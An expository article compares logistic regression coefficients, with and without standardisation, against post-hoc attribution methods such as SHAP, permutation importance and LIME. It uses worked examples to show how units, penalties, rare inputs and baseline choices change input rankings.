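# Do Logistic Regression Coefficients and Post-Hoc Attribution Methods Agree on Which Inputs Matter?

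## Logistic regression and the methods that rank its inputs

Logistic regression is a statistical model that uses a set of inputs to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient is ill or a borrower will default. A fitted model consists of one number per input plus a constant. Anyone can inspect these numbers directly, which is part of why the model is so common in medical research and lending. Over the past two decades, researchers have also developed general methods that score the inputs of any predictive model, including models with too many parameters to read. Analysts apply these methods to logistic regression as well, so one model can have several rankings of its inputs.

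### The model and its coefficients

Logistic regression works on a transformed probability. UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?*, a teaching guide, builds the transformation in two steps. If the probability p of an event is 0.8, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, or four to one. The natural logarithm of the odds, here 1.39, is the log-odds. Log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity, with zero at a probability of one half. The model sets them equal to a weighted sum of the inputs x₁ to xₖ:

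log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

Solving for p gives back a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ)))

The weights β₁ to βₖ are the raw coefficients, and fitting the model means finding the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. A raw coefficient is the change in log-odds when its input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. The odds ratio, exp(β), is the factor by which that one-unit rise multiplies the odds.

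UCLA's example uses 200 students and the outcome "is in an honors class". With the maths score as the only input, the coefficient is 0.156, so each extra point multiplies the odds by 1.17, whatever score the student starts from. Adding sex and reading score to the model, with the same students, lowers the maths coefficient to 0.123 and the odds ratio to 1.13. The coefficient now compares students of the same sex with the same reading score. The coefficient for being female rises from 0.59 when it is the only input to 0.98 when both test scores are included. The meaning of a coefficient therefore depends on which other inputs are in the model.

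The same change in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. Multiplying the odds by 4 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.8, but raises 0.9 only to 0.97. And if the formula contains a product of two inputs (an interaction), no single coefficient describes the effect of changing one of them while the rest stay fixed. When UCLA adds the product of sex and maths score, an extra point of maths adds 0.13 to the log-odds for male students and 0.20 for female students.

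### Reading the parameters or probing the model

Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning* distinguishes interpretability by design from post-hoc interpretability in its chapter *Methods Overview*. In the first, the explanation comes directly from the model's parameters, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression. A post-hoc attribution is a score for each input that an analyst computes after training, either by querying the model on altered data or by taking its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each input changes). Many of these methods need only the model's outputs, so the same code runs on a logistic regression and on a neural network.

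Molnar admits that the border between intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability is blurry, and logistic regression is a borderline case. An analyst has to process the coefficients after training to get odds ratios, and process them further to describe effects on the probability. For a linear model, simple arithmetic on the coefficients produces Shapley values, which most people class as a post-hoc method.

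Explanations also differ in whether they score inputs for one prediction (local) or summarise a whole dataset (global). A coefficient is global in that it is the same for everyone, but its contribution varies from person to person. For example, a coefficient of 0.8 on smoking adds 0.8 to a smoker's log-odds and nothing to a non-smoker's. Comparing coefficients with a local method over a whole dataset therefore requires a rule for combining each input's local scores into one.

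### How three post-hoc methods produce a score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to model predictions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and called the method SHAP. The calculation starts from a baseline, the average prediction when no input is known. It then reveals the inputs of one case one at a time and credits each input with the resulting change in the expected prediction. Because the credit can depend on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, of which there are 24 for four inputs. Suppose the baseline output is 10, revealing A alone raises it to 14, revealing B alone raises it to 12, and revealing both raises it to 20. If A comes first, A is credited with 4 and B with 6. If B comes first, B is credited with 2 and A with 8. The averages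 are 6 for A and 4 for B. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the baseline and the final prediction, which is 10 here. The marginal and conditional versions of the method make different assumptions about the inputs that are still hidden.

A SHAP value describes an input's contribution to a single prediction, and the usual global score for an input is the mean absolute value over a dataset. For example, *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) computes SHAP values on held-out data for a logistic regression and two tree-based models, averages their absolute values for each input, and combines the three sets of scores into one consensus ranking. Without the absolute values, an input that raised half the predictions and lowered the other half by similar amounts would score close to zero.

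Permutation importance gives each input a single score for the whole dataset. *Permutation feature importance*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes the procedure. The analyst scores the fitted model on a table of data, shuffles one column across the rows to break that input's link to the outcome, and scores the model again without refitting it. After repeating the shuffle several times, the analyst subtracts the average shuffled score from the original score to get the input's importance. The results depend on the choice of score. In scikit-learn's example, a regression on diabetes data, four inputs are clearly distinguishable from noise when the score is R² (the share of variance the model accounts for), but only three are when it is mean absolute percentage error. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) traces the technique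 to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. It divides the shuffled error by the original error instead of subtracting, so a value of 2 means that shuffling the input doubles the error. For one model and one error measure, both conventions give the same ranking because the original error is the same for every input.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method builds a small substitute model around a single prediction. It makes many altered copies of the case, each defined by a string of ones and zeros in which a one keeps a feature and a zero replaces it (see the survey *Which LIME should I trust?*, 2025). It then runs the original model on every copy and weights each copy by its closeness to the original case, using exp(−D²/σ²) for a copy at distance D, where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Finally, it picks a limited number of inputs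 and fits a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares. The coefficients of that linear model are the scores. For a classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues normally fit the probability, so LIME on a logistic regression approximates a curve with a straight line even though the model is exactly linear in log-odds. They also warn that an input can matter a great deal across the dataset and hardly at all near one case, or the reverse.

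### Measuring agreement between rankings

The scores from these methods are in different units: a coefficient in log-odds per unit of input, a permutation importance in points of accuracy or error, a LIME weight usually in probability. Comparing the raw numbers makes little sense, and nearly all the data scientists whom Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed took that view. The comparison has to run on orderings and signs. Take two methods that score the same four inputs, with ranks that follow the size of the score and ignore its sign:

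| Input | Score from method 1 | Rank | Score from method 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | 1 | +0.30 | 1 |
| B | −3 | 2 | +0.10 | 3 |
| C | +2 | 3 | +0.20 | 2 |
| D | +1 | 4 | +0.05 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two whole orderings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed orders. With no ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an input's two ranks and n is the number of inputs. Here the differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

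Top-k overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is the share of the k highest-ranked inputs that two explanations have in common. For k = 2, the top inputs are A and B in method 1 and A and C in method 2, so the overlap is 0.5. For k = 3, it is 1. Sign agreement is stricter, because it counts an input only if it is on both lists with the same sign. For k = 3, sign agreement is 2/3, since B pushes the prediction down in method 1 and up in method 2. Sign agreement only makes sense for scores that have a direction, which rules out permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP.

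These measures can disagree about which model's rankings are most stable. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained several kinds of model and compared the global SHAP rankings from 190 pairs of training runs. Over all 47 inputs, the linear model had the most stable ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92. Two tree-based models scored 0.76 to 0.79 because their many near-zero inputs kept changing order at the bottom of the ranking. But the tree-based models had the most stable sets of top five inputs. The study measured that overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared inputs by the number that appear on either list. Two top-five lists with four inputs in common therefore score 4/6, or 0.67, whereas their feature agreement would be 0.8. Any agreement figure should be reported with its measure and its k. Small models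 need particular care because, with four inputs and no ties, Spearman's correlation can only change in steps of 0.2, so swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical rankings lowers it from 1 to 0.8.

### A model with four inputs

The running example is an invented model that predicts whether a person has a certain illness from four inputs. The inputs are independent, so knowing someone's age doesn't help in guessing whether they smoke.

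| Input | Raw coefficient | Odds ratio | Distribution in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.04 per year | 1.04 | normal, mean 45, standard deviation 12 |
| Smoking | 0.8 | 2.23 | 30% yes |
| Blood marker | 0.3 per unit | 1.35 | normal, standard deviation 0.8 |
| Rare condition | 2.0 | 7.39 | 2% yes |

As a formula, with smoking and the rare condition coded 1 for yes and 0 for no:

log-odds = β₀ + 0.04 × age + 0.8 × smoking + 0.3 × marker + 2.0 × condition

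The constant β₀ sets the general level of risk by adding the same amount to everyone's log-odds. Suppose a 45-year-old non-smoker and a 57-year-old smoker have the same marker level and neither has the rare condition. The twelve years of age add 0.48 to the smoker's log-odds and smoking adds 0.8, a total of 1.28, so the smoker's odds are exp(1.28), or about 3.6, times as high as the non-smoker's. If the non-smoker's risk is 5%, the smoker's is about 16%.

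### Two questions a ranking can address

People rank inputs for two purposes that are easy to confuse. They may want to know which inputs a particular model uses, or they may use the model to find out which inputs are related to the outcome in the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with two cases. Someone whose loan application was turned down by a bank's model needs to know about that model, because it made the decision. A biologist searching for the genes behind a leukaemia patient's response to a drug would happily swap one fitted model for another that predicts as well.

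"Related to the outcome" also has more than one meaning. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor might ask whether a biomarker carries information about the disease on its own, whether it adds any once all the others are known, or whether some smaller set of them could replace it. A noisy copy of an informative biomarker carries information on its own but adds none once the original is known. According to the paper, no single importance score can settle more than one of these questions.

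They also prove that a score can describe a model correctly without showing which inputs are related to the outcome. Let the outcome Y and an input X₁ be independent, each normal with variance 1. Let X₂ be an exact copy of X₁, and let the model predict X₁ − X₂. The prediction is always zero, so the mean squared error is 1, the variance of Y. Shuffling X₁ stops the two copies from cancelling, and the error rises to 3, the sum of the variances of Y, the shuffled X₁ and X₂. Permutation importance therefore gives X₁ a score of 2, though X₁ has nothing to do with Y. The coefficients, +1 and −1, also make both inputs look important. The two methods agree and both describe the formula correctly, but an analyst who took their agreement as evidence about Y would be wrong.

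The people who design and maintain these methods tend to distinguish an input's importance to a model from its importance in the data. Fisher and colleagues prefer the term "model reliance" to "importance" for this reason. The scikit-learn guide warns that an input of low importance to a bad model could be very important to a good one, and *xplainfi* (2026), which documents an R package, separates reliance under a particular way of disturbing the data from statistical dependence in general. The same caution applies to coefficients. Molnar's condition for interpreting a model in place of the data is that the model's structure reflects the world, an assumption that inspecting the model cannot confirm.

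Suppose a hospital had fitted the model in the four-input example to 500 patients. About ten of them would have the rare condition. The coefficient of 2.0 describes the model exactly, since the formula adds 2.0 to the log-odds of every patient who has the condition. But its value as evidence that the condition raises the risk of the illness depends on those ten patients.

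## How units and standardisation change the order of the coefficients

In the four-input example, the rare condition has the largest coefficient, 2.0, and age has the smallest, 0.04. That order depends on measuring age in years. If the hospital records age in decades, the coefficient becomes 0.4, because one unit now covers ten years, and age moves ahead of the blood marker, whose coefficient is 0.3. In centuries, the coefficient is 4.0 and age comes first. All three versions of the model give every patient the same risk. For a 57-year-old, for example, 0.04 × 57, 0.4 × 5.7 and 4.0 × 0.57 all equal 2.28.

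In *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, Gelman (2007) cites a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on height. The slope is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles, but the t-statistics and p-values are the same in all three. Raw coefficients can therefore rank inputs only if one unit means something comparable for each input, as it might for several test scores on the same scale.

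### The standardised coefficient and its variants

The usual remedy is to multiply each raw coefficient by the standard deviation of its input. The result, the standardised coefficient, is the change in log-odds for a rise of one standard deviation. The units cancel, since a standard deviation of 12 years is also one of 1.2 decades, and 0.04 × 12 equals 0.4 × 1.2. For a yes-or-no input with a share q of yeses, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.46 for smoking (30% yes) and 0.14 for the rare condition (2% yes). The standardised coefficients are therefore:

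- Age: 0.04 × 12 = 0.48
- Smoking: 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.37
- Rare condition: 2.0 × 0.14 = 0.28
- Blood marker: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

Standardising moves age from last to first and the rare condition from first to third. Spearman's correlation between the raw and standardised orders is −0.4, although both come from the same fitted model.

Dividing by one standard deviation is awkward when a model mixes numeric and yes-or-no inputs. Gelman points out that an evenly split yes-or-no input has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a one-standard-deviation step might run from 0.25 to 0.75, values the input never takes. The full step from no to yes is two standard deviations, so Gelman divides numeric inputs by two standard deviations and leaves yes-or-no inputs as they are. This works less well for rare traits. Two standard deviations of an input split 90/10 are only 0.6, and Gelman acknowledges that comparing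 no with yes could overstate such an input's importance.

A third option is to multiply the coefficient by the input's range, its largest observed value minus its smallest. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, warn that scaling by extremes is sensitive to outliers and, for normally distributed data, to sample size. In a sample of 500, the range of a normal input is typically about 6.1 standard deviations. The table applies all the scalings to the example, with ranks in brackets.

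| Input | Raw | One standard deviation | Two standard deviations, yes-or-no inputs unscaled | Range, 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.04 (4) | 0.48 (1) | 0.96 (2) | 2.9 (1) |
| Smoking | 0.8 (2) | 0.37 (2) | 0.8 (3) | 0.8 (4) |
| Blood marker | 0.3 (3) | 0.24 (4) | 0.48 (4) | 1.5 (3) |
| Rare condition | 2.0 (1) | 0.28 (3) | 2.0 (1) | 2.0 (2) |

Each column ranks the inputs in a different order, and mean absolute SHAP gives a fifth order (age, smoking, marker, condition). The last column also depends on sample size. In a sample of 100,000, the typical range grows to about 8.8 standard deviations, which raises the marker's value to 2.1 and ranks it above the rare condition.

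Some software also standardises the outcome, which does not change the order of the coefficients because it divides them all by the same number. That number comes from an equivalent description of logistic regression, in which each person has an unobserved propensity and the outcome is yes when the propensity is above zero. The propensity is the weighted sum of the inputs plus a random error whose variance is always 3.29, and each coefficient is divided by the propensity's standard deviation. Williams (2024), in *Standardized Coefficients in Logistic Regression*, a teaching handout, works through a model of which of 32 students got an A, where this standard deviation is 2.69. The raw coefficient for a student's grade average is 2.83. Multiplying it by the input's standard deviation gives 1.32, and dividing that by 2.69 gives 0.49. Williams notes that standardising the inputs alone is enough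 for comparing them.

*Six Approaches to Calculating Standardized Logistic Regression Coefficients* (2004) compares six ways to standardise the coefficients and rates dividing each coefficient by its standard error as the least attractive. This was also the approach most readily available in software at the time. A standard error shrinks as data accumulate, so the ratio mixes the size of an effect with the precision of its estimate. The rare condition would score low on this ratio in a hospital with only ten such patients, however large its effect.

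### The case against standardising

Epidemiologists criticised the use of standardised coefficients early, in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations* (Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui, 1986). The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* cites that paper among decades of criticism. Its central objection is that a standardised coefficient confounds the relationship between two variables with how much they happen to vary in the sample.

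Suppose a clinic for older people uses the example model unchanged. Its patients' ages have a standard deviation of 6 years instead of 12, and 20% of them have the rare condition instead of 2%. The standardised coefficient for age falls from 0.48 to 0.24, and the one for the condition rises from 0.28 to 0.80. A year of age and a diagnosis still add the same amounts to the log-odds, so comparing the two sets of standardised coefficients would lead to the wrong conclusion that age matters less in the clinic. Williams raises the same problem for groups within one study, and adds that a one-standard-deviation increase in a variable like gender makes no sense.

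A subtler objection, which Gelman credits to Bring (1994), is that the coefficient and the standard deviation it is multiplied by describe different groups of people. The coefficient applies to a comparison between people who are alike on all the other inputs, but the standard deviation measures how much the input varies among everybody. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, each varies only 44% as much among people with the same value of the other as it does among everybody. This mismatch disappears in the four-input example because the inputs are independent, but inputs in real medical data seldom are.

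Gelman concedes that rescaling solves neither this problem nor those of causality and comparison between datasets. He defends it on practical grounds, because most published regressions use whatever coding was in the data file, which is worse. In a logistic regression predicting rodents in New York apartments, the raw coefficients for physical defects and for Hispanic residents are nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.51. But the coefficient for defects is per defect, and apartments differ by several. When the number of defects is divided by two standard deviations, its coefficient becomes 1.47, while the coefficient for Hispanic residents is still 0.51.

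How much the objection matters depends on what the ranking is for. The spread of ages in one hospital is irrelevant to what a year of age does to the risk of illness, but it is needed to explain why the model gives the hospital's patients such different risks, because an input that hardly varies cannot produce large differences between predictions. Permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP also depend on the spread of the inputs, so the critics' argument applies equally to reading those scores as effects. An analyst can also avoid standard deviations by stating the comparison directly, another option on Gelman's list. In the example, being 60 rather than 30 adds 1.2 to the log-odds, more than smoking and less than the rare condition.

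### Categories and the reference category

Categorical inputs, such as city district or roof type, have no units to convert. Analysts usually turn each one into a set of yes-or-no columns, one per category (one-hot encoding), and each column gets its own coefficient. Adding 5 to all of these coefficients and subtracting 5 from the model's constant leaves every prediction unchanged, so only the differences between the coefficients are meaningful. The standard solution is to drop one category, the reference, and read the other coefficients as differences from it.

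UBC's *Feature importances and model transparency* (2024), a set of course notes, describes a linear model of house prices in which the coefficients for land with a gentle, moderate and severe slope are $469, $7,419 and −$7,888. With gentle as the reference category, the coefficient for moderate is $6,950 and for severe −$8,356. With severe as the reference, the coefficient for moderate is $15,306. The arithmetic is the same for log-odds. A list that ranks one-hot columns by the size of their coefficients can therefore put "moderate slope" near the top or well down, depending on which category is the reference, and that is often just the first in alphabetical order.

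A ranking of inputs needs a single score for each categorical input. Gelman treats the categorical input as a numeric one, whose value for each person is the coefficient of that person's category, and uses twice its standard deviation as the score. For ethnicity in the rodent model, the score is about 1.30, just below that of defects. Changing the reference category shifts all the values by the same amount, so their standard deviation doesn't change.

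### Penalties make the fit depend on the scale

Rescaling the inputs changes the predictions as well as the coefficients when the analyst fits the model with a penalty, a term that discourages large coefficients to prevent overfitting. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of squared coefficients to the quantity that the fit minimises. The lasso instead adds a multiple of the sum of their absolute values, which can set some coefficients to exactly zero and so drop those inputs.

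A coefficient of 0.04 for age in years adds 0.0016λ to a ridge penalty, while the equivalent coefficient of 0.4 for age in decades adds 0.16λ, a hundred times as much. The fit in decades will therefore shrink the effect of age more, and the two models will predict different risks. Larsson and Wallin show that the choice of scaling can have a large effect. They ran the lasso on four public datasets, once after standardising the inputs and once after dividing each by its largest absolute value. For a dataset on triazines, a family of chemical compounds, the five inputs with the largest coefficients under the first scaling all had a coefficient of zero under the second.

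Ridge shrinks the coefficients of rare yes-or-no inputs the most when the inputs are left unscaled. Larsson and Wallin show that in linear regression with uncorrelated inputs and no noise, ridge keeps a fraction nv/(nv + λ) of the true coefficient of an unscaled yes-or-no input, where n is the number of rows, q is the share of rows with a yes, and v = q(1 − q) is the input's variance. With 500 patients and λ = 10, a smoking coefficient of 0.8 shrinks to 105/115 of its size, or 0.73, and a rare-condition coefficient of 2.0 shrinks to 9.8/19.8 of its size, or 0.99. Dividing both inputs by their standard deviations before the fit makes the fraction 500/510 for each.

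The lasso subtracts from a coefficient instead of dividing it. On unscaled inputs it subtracts λ/(nv), so at λ = 20 smoking falls to 0.61, and the rare condition drops out of the model because it would lose 2.04. Standardising the inputs reduces this difference but doesn't remove it, since the condition then loses 0.29 and smoking 0.09. Dividing each input by its variance takes 0.04 off both coefficients, but makes the estimates for rare inputs noisier. In a simulation with 500 rows and 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, the lasso without scaling consistently gave a coefficient of zero to an input whose true coefficient was 1, because 99% of the rows had the same value for that input.

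The coefficients of a categorical input can also depend on which category is the reference. Gertheiss and Tutz (2010), in *Sparse modeling of categorial explanatory variables*, analysed rents in 2,053 Munich households across 25 districts. With one district as the reference, the lasso shrinks every other district towards it, so the choice of reference affects which districts get a coefficient of zero, and relabelling the categories changes the fitted model. They instead penalise the differences between all pairs of districts, which merges similar districts and favours none.

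Readers of a penalised model therefore need to know how its inputs were scaled before the fit. Multiplying the coefficients by standard deviations afterwards does not undo uneven shrinkage or restore an input that the lasso has removed. Penalties also affect how the model divides weight among correlated inputs. Scaling can change scores on benchmarks that treat coefficients as the right answer.

### Comparing coefficients across models

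Unlike linear regression coefficients, logistic coefficients also grow when the analyst adds a useful predictor that is unrelated to the inputs already in the model. In *Logistic Regression*, Mood (2010) constructed data in which IQ and sex are uncorrelated and both affect whether a student goes to university. With IQ alone in the model, its coefficient is 0.80. Adding sex, with a coefficient of 2.0, raises it to 0.99.

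The cause is easy to check with those coefficients rounded to 1 for IQ and 2 for sex. If boys have a log-odds of −1 and equally many girls have a log-odds of +1, their probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, which average 0.50. One more unit of IQ raises the log-odds to 0 and 2 and the probabilities to 0.50 and 0.88, which average 0.69. A probability of 0.50 has a log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.69 has a log-odds of 0.80. A unit of IQ therefore adds 1 to every student's log-odds but only 0.80 to the log-odds of the average probability, and a model that ignores sex can only estimate the 0.80.

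In terms of the unobserved propensity, the error variance is fixed at 3.29, so any variation that the model fails to explain has to go somewhere, and it compresses the coefficients. Leaving out an unrelated input with coefficient β₂ multiplies the others by approximately

√(3.29 / (3.29 + β₂² × variance of the omitted input))

Mood tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 cases each, with a true coefficient of 1 for the included input and an omitted input of variance 1. When the omitted input's coefficient was 0.5, 1 and 2, the estimates averaged 0.95, 0.84 and 0.61, each somewhat lower than the formula gives. In the four-input example, a model with smoking alone would lower its coefficient only slightly, from 0.8 to about 0.76. The same effect could explain some of the rise in UCLA's coefficient for female students, from 0.59 to 0.98, when the model included test scores.

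The compression applies equally to every remaining coefficient, so it does not change their order within a model, but it does make their sizes hard to compare across models. If smoking has a coefficient of 0.8 in one hospital's model and 0.6 in another's, smoking may be less harmful in the second hospital, or the second model may explain less. Dividing each coefficient by the standard deviation of its model's propensity makes coefficients comparable across models fitted to the same sample. Another remedy is to use the average change in probability per unit of the input. In one of Mood's examples, this goes from 0.143 to 0.142 when a second predictor is added, while the coefficient goes from 0.63 to 1.01.

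Comparisons between groups are harder, since nobody knows how much unexplained variation each group has. Allison's 1999 test relies on the fact that this variation rescales all of a group's coefficients by the same factor. As Mood explains, testing a particular coefficient this way requires assuming that at least one other true coefficient is the same in both groups, which the data cannot establish.

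In *Logistic regression*, a reply to Mood, Buis (2015) rejects part of the diagnosis. Buis argues that a probability expresses how sure one can be given certain information, so a model with more predictors estimates a different probability, and its coefficients should grow as certainty does. Buis accepts that comparing coefficients across models with different predictors is a mistake, but defends comparing them across groups as an accurate description of how the odds differ. That defence holds for description, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether smoking does more harm to women than to men, unless the unmeasured causes of illness have the same distribution in both.

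## Shapley values on the log-odds scale

On the log-odds scale, mean absolute SHAP ranks the inputs of the four-input example in the same order as the standardised coefficients, except that the blood marker and the rare condition swap places. Both scores multiply the size of the raw coefficient by a measure of how much the input varies, and they differ only in that measure. The measure in mean absolute SHAP follows from the formula for a single patient's Shapley values.

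### The same contribution in every order

The Shapley calculation needs an output for every set of inputs that might be known. In the marginal version, the known inputs keep the patient's own values, the hidden ones take values from the population without regard to the known ones, and the output is the average over those values. The log-odds are a weighted sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each hidden input therefore contributes its coefficient times its population mean, μ:

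output with set S known = β₀ + (sum of βⱼxⱼ over known inputs) + (sum of βⱼμⱼ over hidden inputs)

Revealing input i moves it from the hidden inputs to the known ones. The term βᵢxᵢ takes the place of βᵢμᵢ and every other term stays as it was, so the output changes by

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

This expression does not depend on S. Input i therefore adds the same amount no matter when it is revealed, and its average over all 24 orders of the four inputs is that amount. The proof also holds for correlated inputs, because the marginal version ignores correlation. In the conditional version, revealing one of two correlated inputs also changes the expected value of the other, so the amount each adds depends on the order.

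Take the 57-year-old smoker from the example, with an average marker level and without the rare condition:

- Age: 0.04 × (57 − 45) = 0.48
- Smoking: 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56
- Blood marker: 0
- Rare condition: 2.0 × (0 − 0.02) = −0.04

The values add up to 1.00, so this patient's log-odds are 1.00 above the population average. The values for the 45-year-old non-smoker add up to −0.28. The difference between the two patients is 1.28, which matches the difference read directly from the coefficients.

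Software usually estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orders, because the number of orders grows quickly with the number of inputs. On the log-odds scale, one order is enough. Chen and colleagues simulated a linear model with three independent inputs, with means of 0 and coefficients of 1, 2 and 3. For a case in which every input equals 1, the estimates were exactly 1, 2 and 3, with no sampling error.

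Interactions make the order matter in the marginal version. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, write an input's Shapley value as its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. In the earlier example of two inputs with a baseline of 10, revealing A alone added 4, revealing B alone added 2, and revealing both added 10. The interaction is the remaining 4. Each input gets half of it, so A's Shapley value is 6 and B's is 4, the same as averaging over the orders.

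A logistic regression has no interactions in its log-odds unless the analyst includes a product of inputs. The simple formula fails for UCLA's model, which includes the product of sex and maths score, so an extra point of maths adds 0.13 to the log-odds for male students and 0.20 for female students. Suppose half the students are female, sex is unrelated to maths score, and a female student scores 10 points above average. Revealing her maths score before her sex adds 1.65 to the log-odds, because the slope is then the average of the male and female slopes. Revealing it after her sex adds 2.0. The Shapley value is the average of these, about 1.8, or 0.18 per point, which matches neither slope in the model.

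### From single patients to a global ranking

Mean absolute SHAP averages the size of these contributions over the dataset. The coefficient is the same for everyone, so it comes out of the average:

mean of |βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)| = |βᵢ| × mean of |xᵢ − μᵢ|

The last factor is the input's mean absolute deviation, its average distance from its own mean. For a normal input it is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. For a yes-or-no input with a share q of yeses, a share q of people are at a distance of 1 − q from the mean and a share 1 − q are at a distance of q. The average distance is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). For smoking this is 0.42 and for the rare condition 0.039. Ranks are in brackets:

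| Input | Raw coefficient | Standard deviation | Mean absolute deviation | Standardised coefficient | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.04 | 12 | 9.6 | 0.48 (1) | 0.38 (1) |
| Smoking | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.37 (2) | 0.34 (2) |
| Blood marker | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.24 (4) | 0.19 (3) |
| Rare condition | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.039 | 0.28 (3) | 0.08 (4) |

An input's SHAP values average zero over the population, so their root mean square equals their standard deviation, which is |βᵢ| times the standard deviation of the input. This is the size of the standardised coefficient. Ranking inputs by the root mean square of their SHAP values, instead of the mean absolute value, would therefore reproduce the order of the standardised coefficients exactly. The two rankings differ only because squaring gives more weight to a few large contributions than averaging absolute values does.

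### When the two orders match

An input's mean absolute SHAP value is the absolute value of its standardised coefficient times r, the ratio of the input's mean absolute deviation to its standard deviation. This ratio depends only on the shape of the input's distribution and is never above 1.

| Distribution of the input | r |
|---|---|
| Yes or no, 50% yes | 1.00 |
| Yes or no, 30% yes | 0.92 |
| Uniform (every value in a range equally likely) | 0.87 |
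| Normal | 0.80 |
| Yes or no, 20% yes | 0.80 |
| Exponential (many small values, a long tail of large ones) | 0.74 |
| Yes or no, 2% yes | 0.28 |

If r is the same for every input, standardised coefficients and mean absolute SHAP rank the inputs in the same order. r is the same when all the inputs are normal, whatever their units, or when all are yes-or-no inputs with the same share of yeses. Otherwise the order of a pair can differ. If input A has a larger standardised coefficient than input B, mean absolute SHAP ranks B above A exactly when B's r divided by A's r is greater than A's standardised coefficient divided by B's. The condition's standardised coefficient is 1.17 times the marker's, but the marker's r is 2.85 times the condition's, so they swap. Age's standardised coefficient is 1.31 times smoking's, and smoking's r is only 1.15 times age's, so they keep their order.

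If every input is either normally distributed or a yes-or-no variable with 20% to 80% yeses, r lies between 0.80 and 1, so two inputs can swap ranks only if their standardised coefficients are within about 25% of each other. Rare traits and inputs with long tails cause the larger disagreements. An imperfect correlation between the two rankings of one model is therefore not evidence that either calculation went wrong.

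The rare condition ranks last globally, but it contributes a lot for the few patients who have it. Its contribution is 2.0 × (1 − 0.02) = 1.96 for each of them and −0.04 for each of the other 98%. A patient would have to be 94 for age to contribute as much as 1.96. The condition still ranks last because the ranking uses the average absolute contribution over all patients, and each of the two groups adds only 0.039 to that average. Anyone who used the ranking to shorten a form would drop the question that matters most for 2% of patients.

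Mean absolute SHAP is also more sensitive than the standardised coefficient to a rare trait's prevalence. In the clinic for older people, where 20% of patients have the condition, its standardised coefficient is almost three times as large as in the original population. Its mean absolute SHAP is about eight times as large, rising from 0.08 to 0.64, which moves the condition from last place to first. It therefore makes sense to report the share of patients with a rare trait, and the contribution for a patient who has it, alongside the mean absolute SHAP.

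### The choice of baseline

The mean in the formula can be replaced by any reference value rᵢ. The contributions βᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) then add up to the difference between the patient's log-odds and those of a person with the reference values. Enouen and Liu distinguish baseline Shapley values, which fill in hidden inputs from one fixed reference case, from marginal ones, which average over a distribution. In a linear model the two are equal if the fixed case has the average value of every input, so only the mean of the background data affects the result.

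The table gives the contributions for the 57-year-old smoker without the rare condition under five baselines. It leaves out the marker.

| Baseline | Age | Smoking | Rare condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every input | 2.28 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Average of the population | 0.48 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| Average of all smokers | 0.48 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 45-year-old non-smoker, no condition | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0 |
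| 30-year-old non-smoker, no condition | 1.08 | 0.80 | 0 |

Age ranks first with three of these baselines, and smoking ranks first with the other two. Smoking contributes nothing when the baseline is the average smoker, because the patient also smokes. Each row correctly describes the same model but compares the patient with a different baseline.

Zero is the hardest baseline to justify. An age of zero describes a newborn, and the example model was never meant for newborns. Scores against a zero baseline also depend on where the input's scale starts. If the hospital recorded year of birth instead of age, the coefficient would become −0.04 and the constant would change to keep every prediction the same. For a patient born in 1969, the contribution against a zero baseline would go from 2.28 to about −79. Against the population mean, it would still be 0.48, because the patient's year of birth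 is 12 below the average and the coefficient is negative. Zero is a sensible baseline when it has a clear meaning, such as "does not smoke", or when the analyst has centred the inputs on their means, which makes the two baselines the same.

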